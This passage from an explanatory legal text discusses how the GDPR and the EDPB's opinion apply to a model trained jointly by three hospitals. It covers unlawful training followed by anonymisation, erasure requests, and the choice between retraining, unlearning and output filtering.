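The rule for anonymised models could give developers an incentive to train unlawfully, anonymise the result and keep the benefit. The EDPB partly addresses this by stressing that authorities can still take the same corrective measures as before against the training and the anonymisation. A developer would therefore take a considerable risk, though a smaller one if the infringement were discovered only after years of sales. National law may be stricter. The EDPB notes that Italy's data protection code prohibits using data processed in breach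 of data protection rules.

### Erasure after training

The controllers must answer erasure requests, even if the software company ran the training as their processor. A patient of hospital C can therefore send a request to any of the three hospitals, or to the company if it is also a joint controller.

If her request is justified, hospital C deletes her row and tells the company to delete any stored updates that contain her data. If the shared model is anonymous, there is nothing in it to erase. If it is not, the controllers have to deal with the model as well. They have several options, and the EDPB's opinion does not specify when one person's request requires retraining.

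- **Retraining without her record** removes her influence completely. For a simple model it takes little computing, but all three hospitals must take part and still have their training copies. If they deleted those copies on schedule, they would have to extract the records again.
- **Unlearning** means adjusting the trained model to remove the effect of particular records. The EDPB mentions such techniques as additional safeguards, but describes them only as attempts to remove or suppress personal data.
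- **Filtering the output** stops the model from revealing her data to users. It does not change the weights, so anyone who has a copy of them could still try to extract the data.

The hospitals could collect justified requests and retrain once a month, which would meet the normal deadline for a reply. The GDPR's research exception will rarely help them refuse, because losing one record in 20,000 hardly impairs a study. A developer whose training run costs millions has a stronger argument that retraining for one person is disproportionate. That is a good reason to limit what the model retains from the start, for example with differential privacy.

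If hospital D has bought the model and it contains personal data, D must answer requests about its own copy. The developers can meet their duty to notify D of an erasure only if they know who has the model. A sales contract should therefore oblige buyers to install corrected versions. If anyone can download the model anonymously, the developers cannot know whom to notify.
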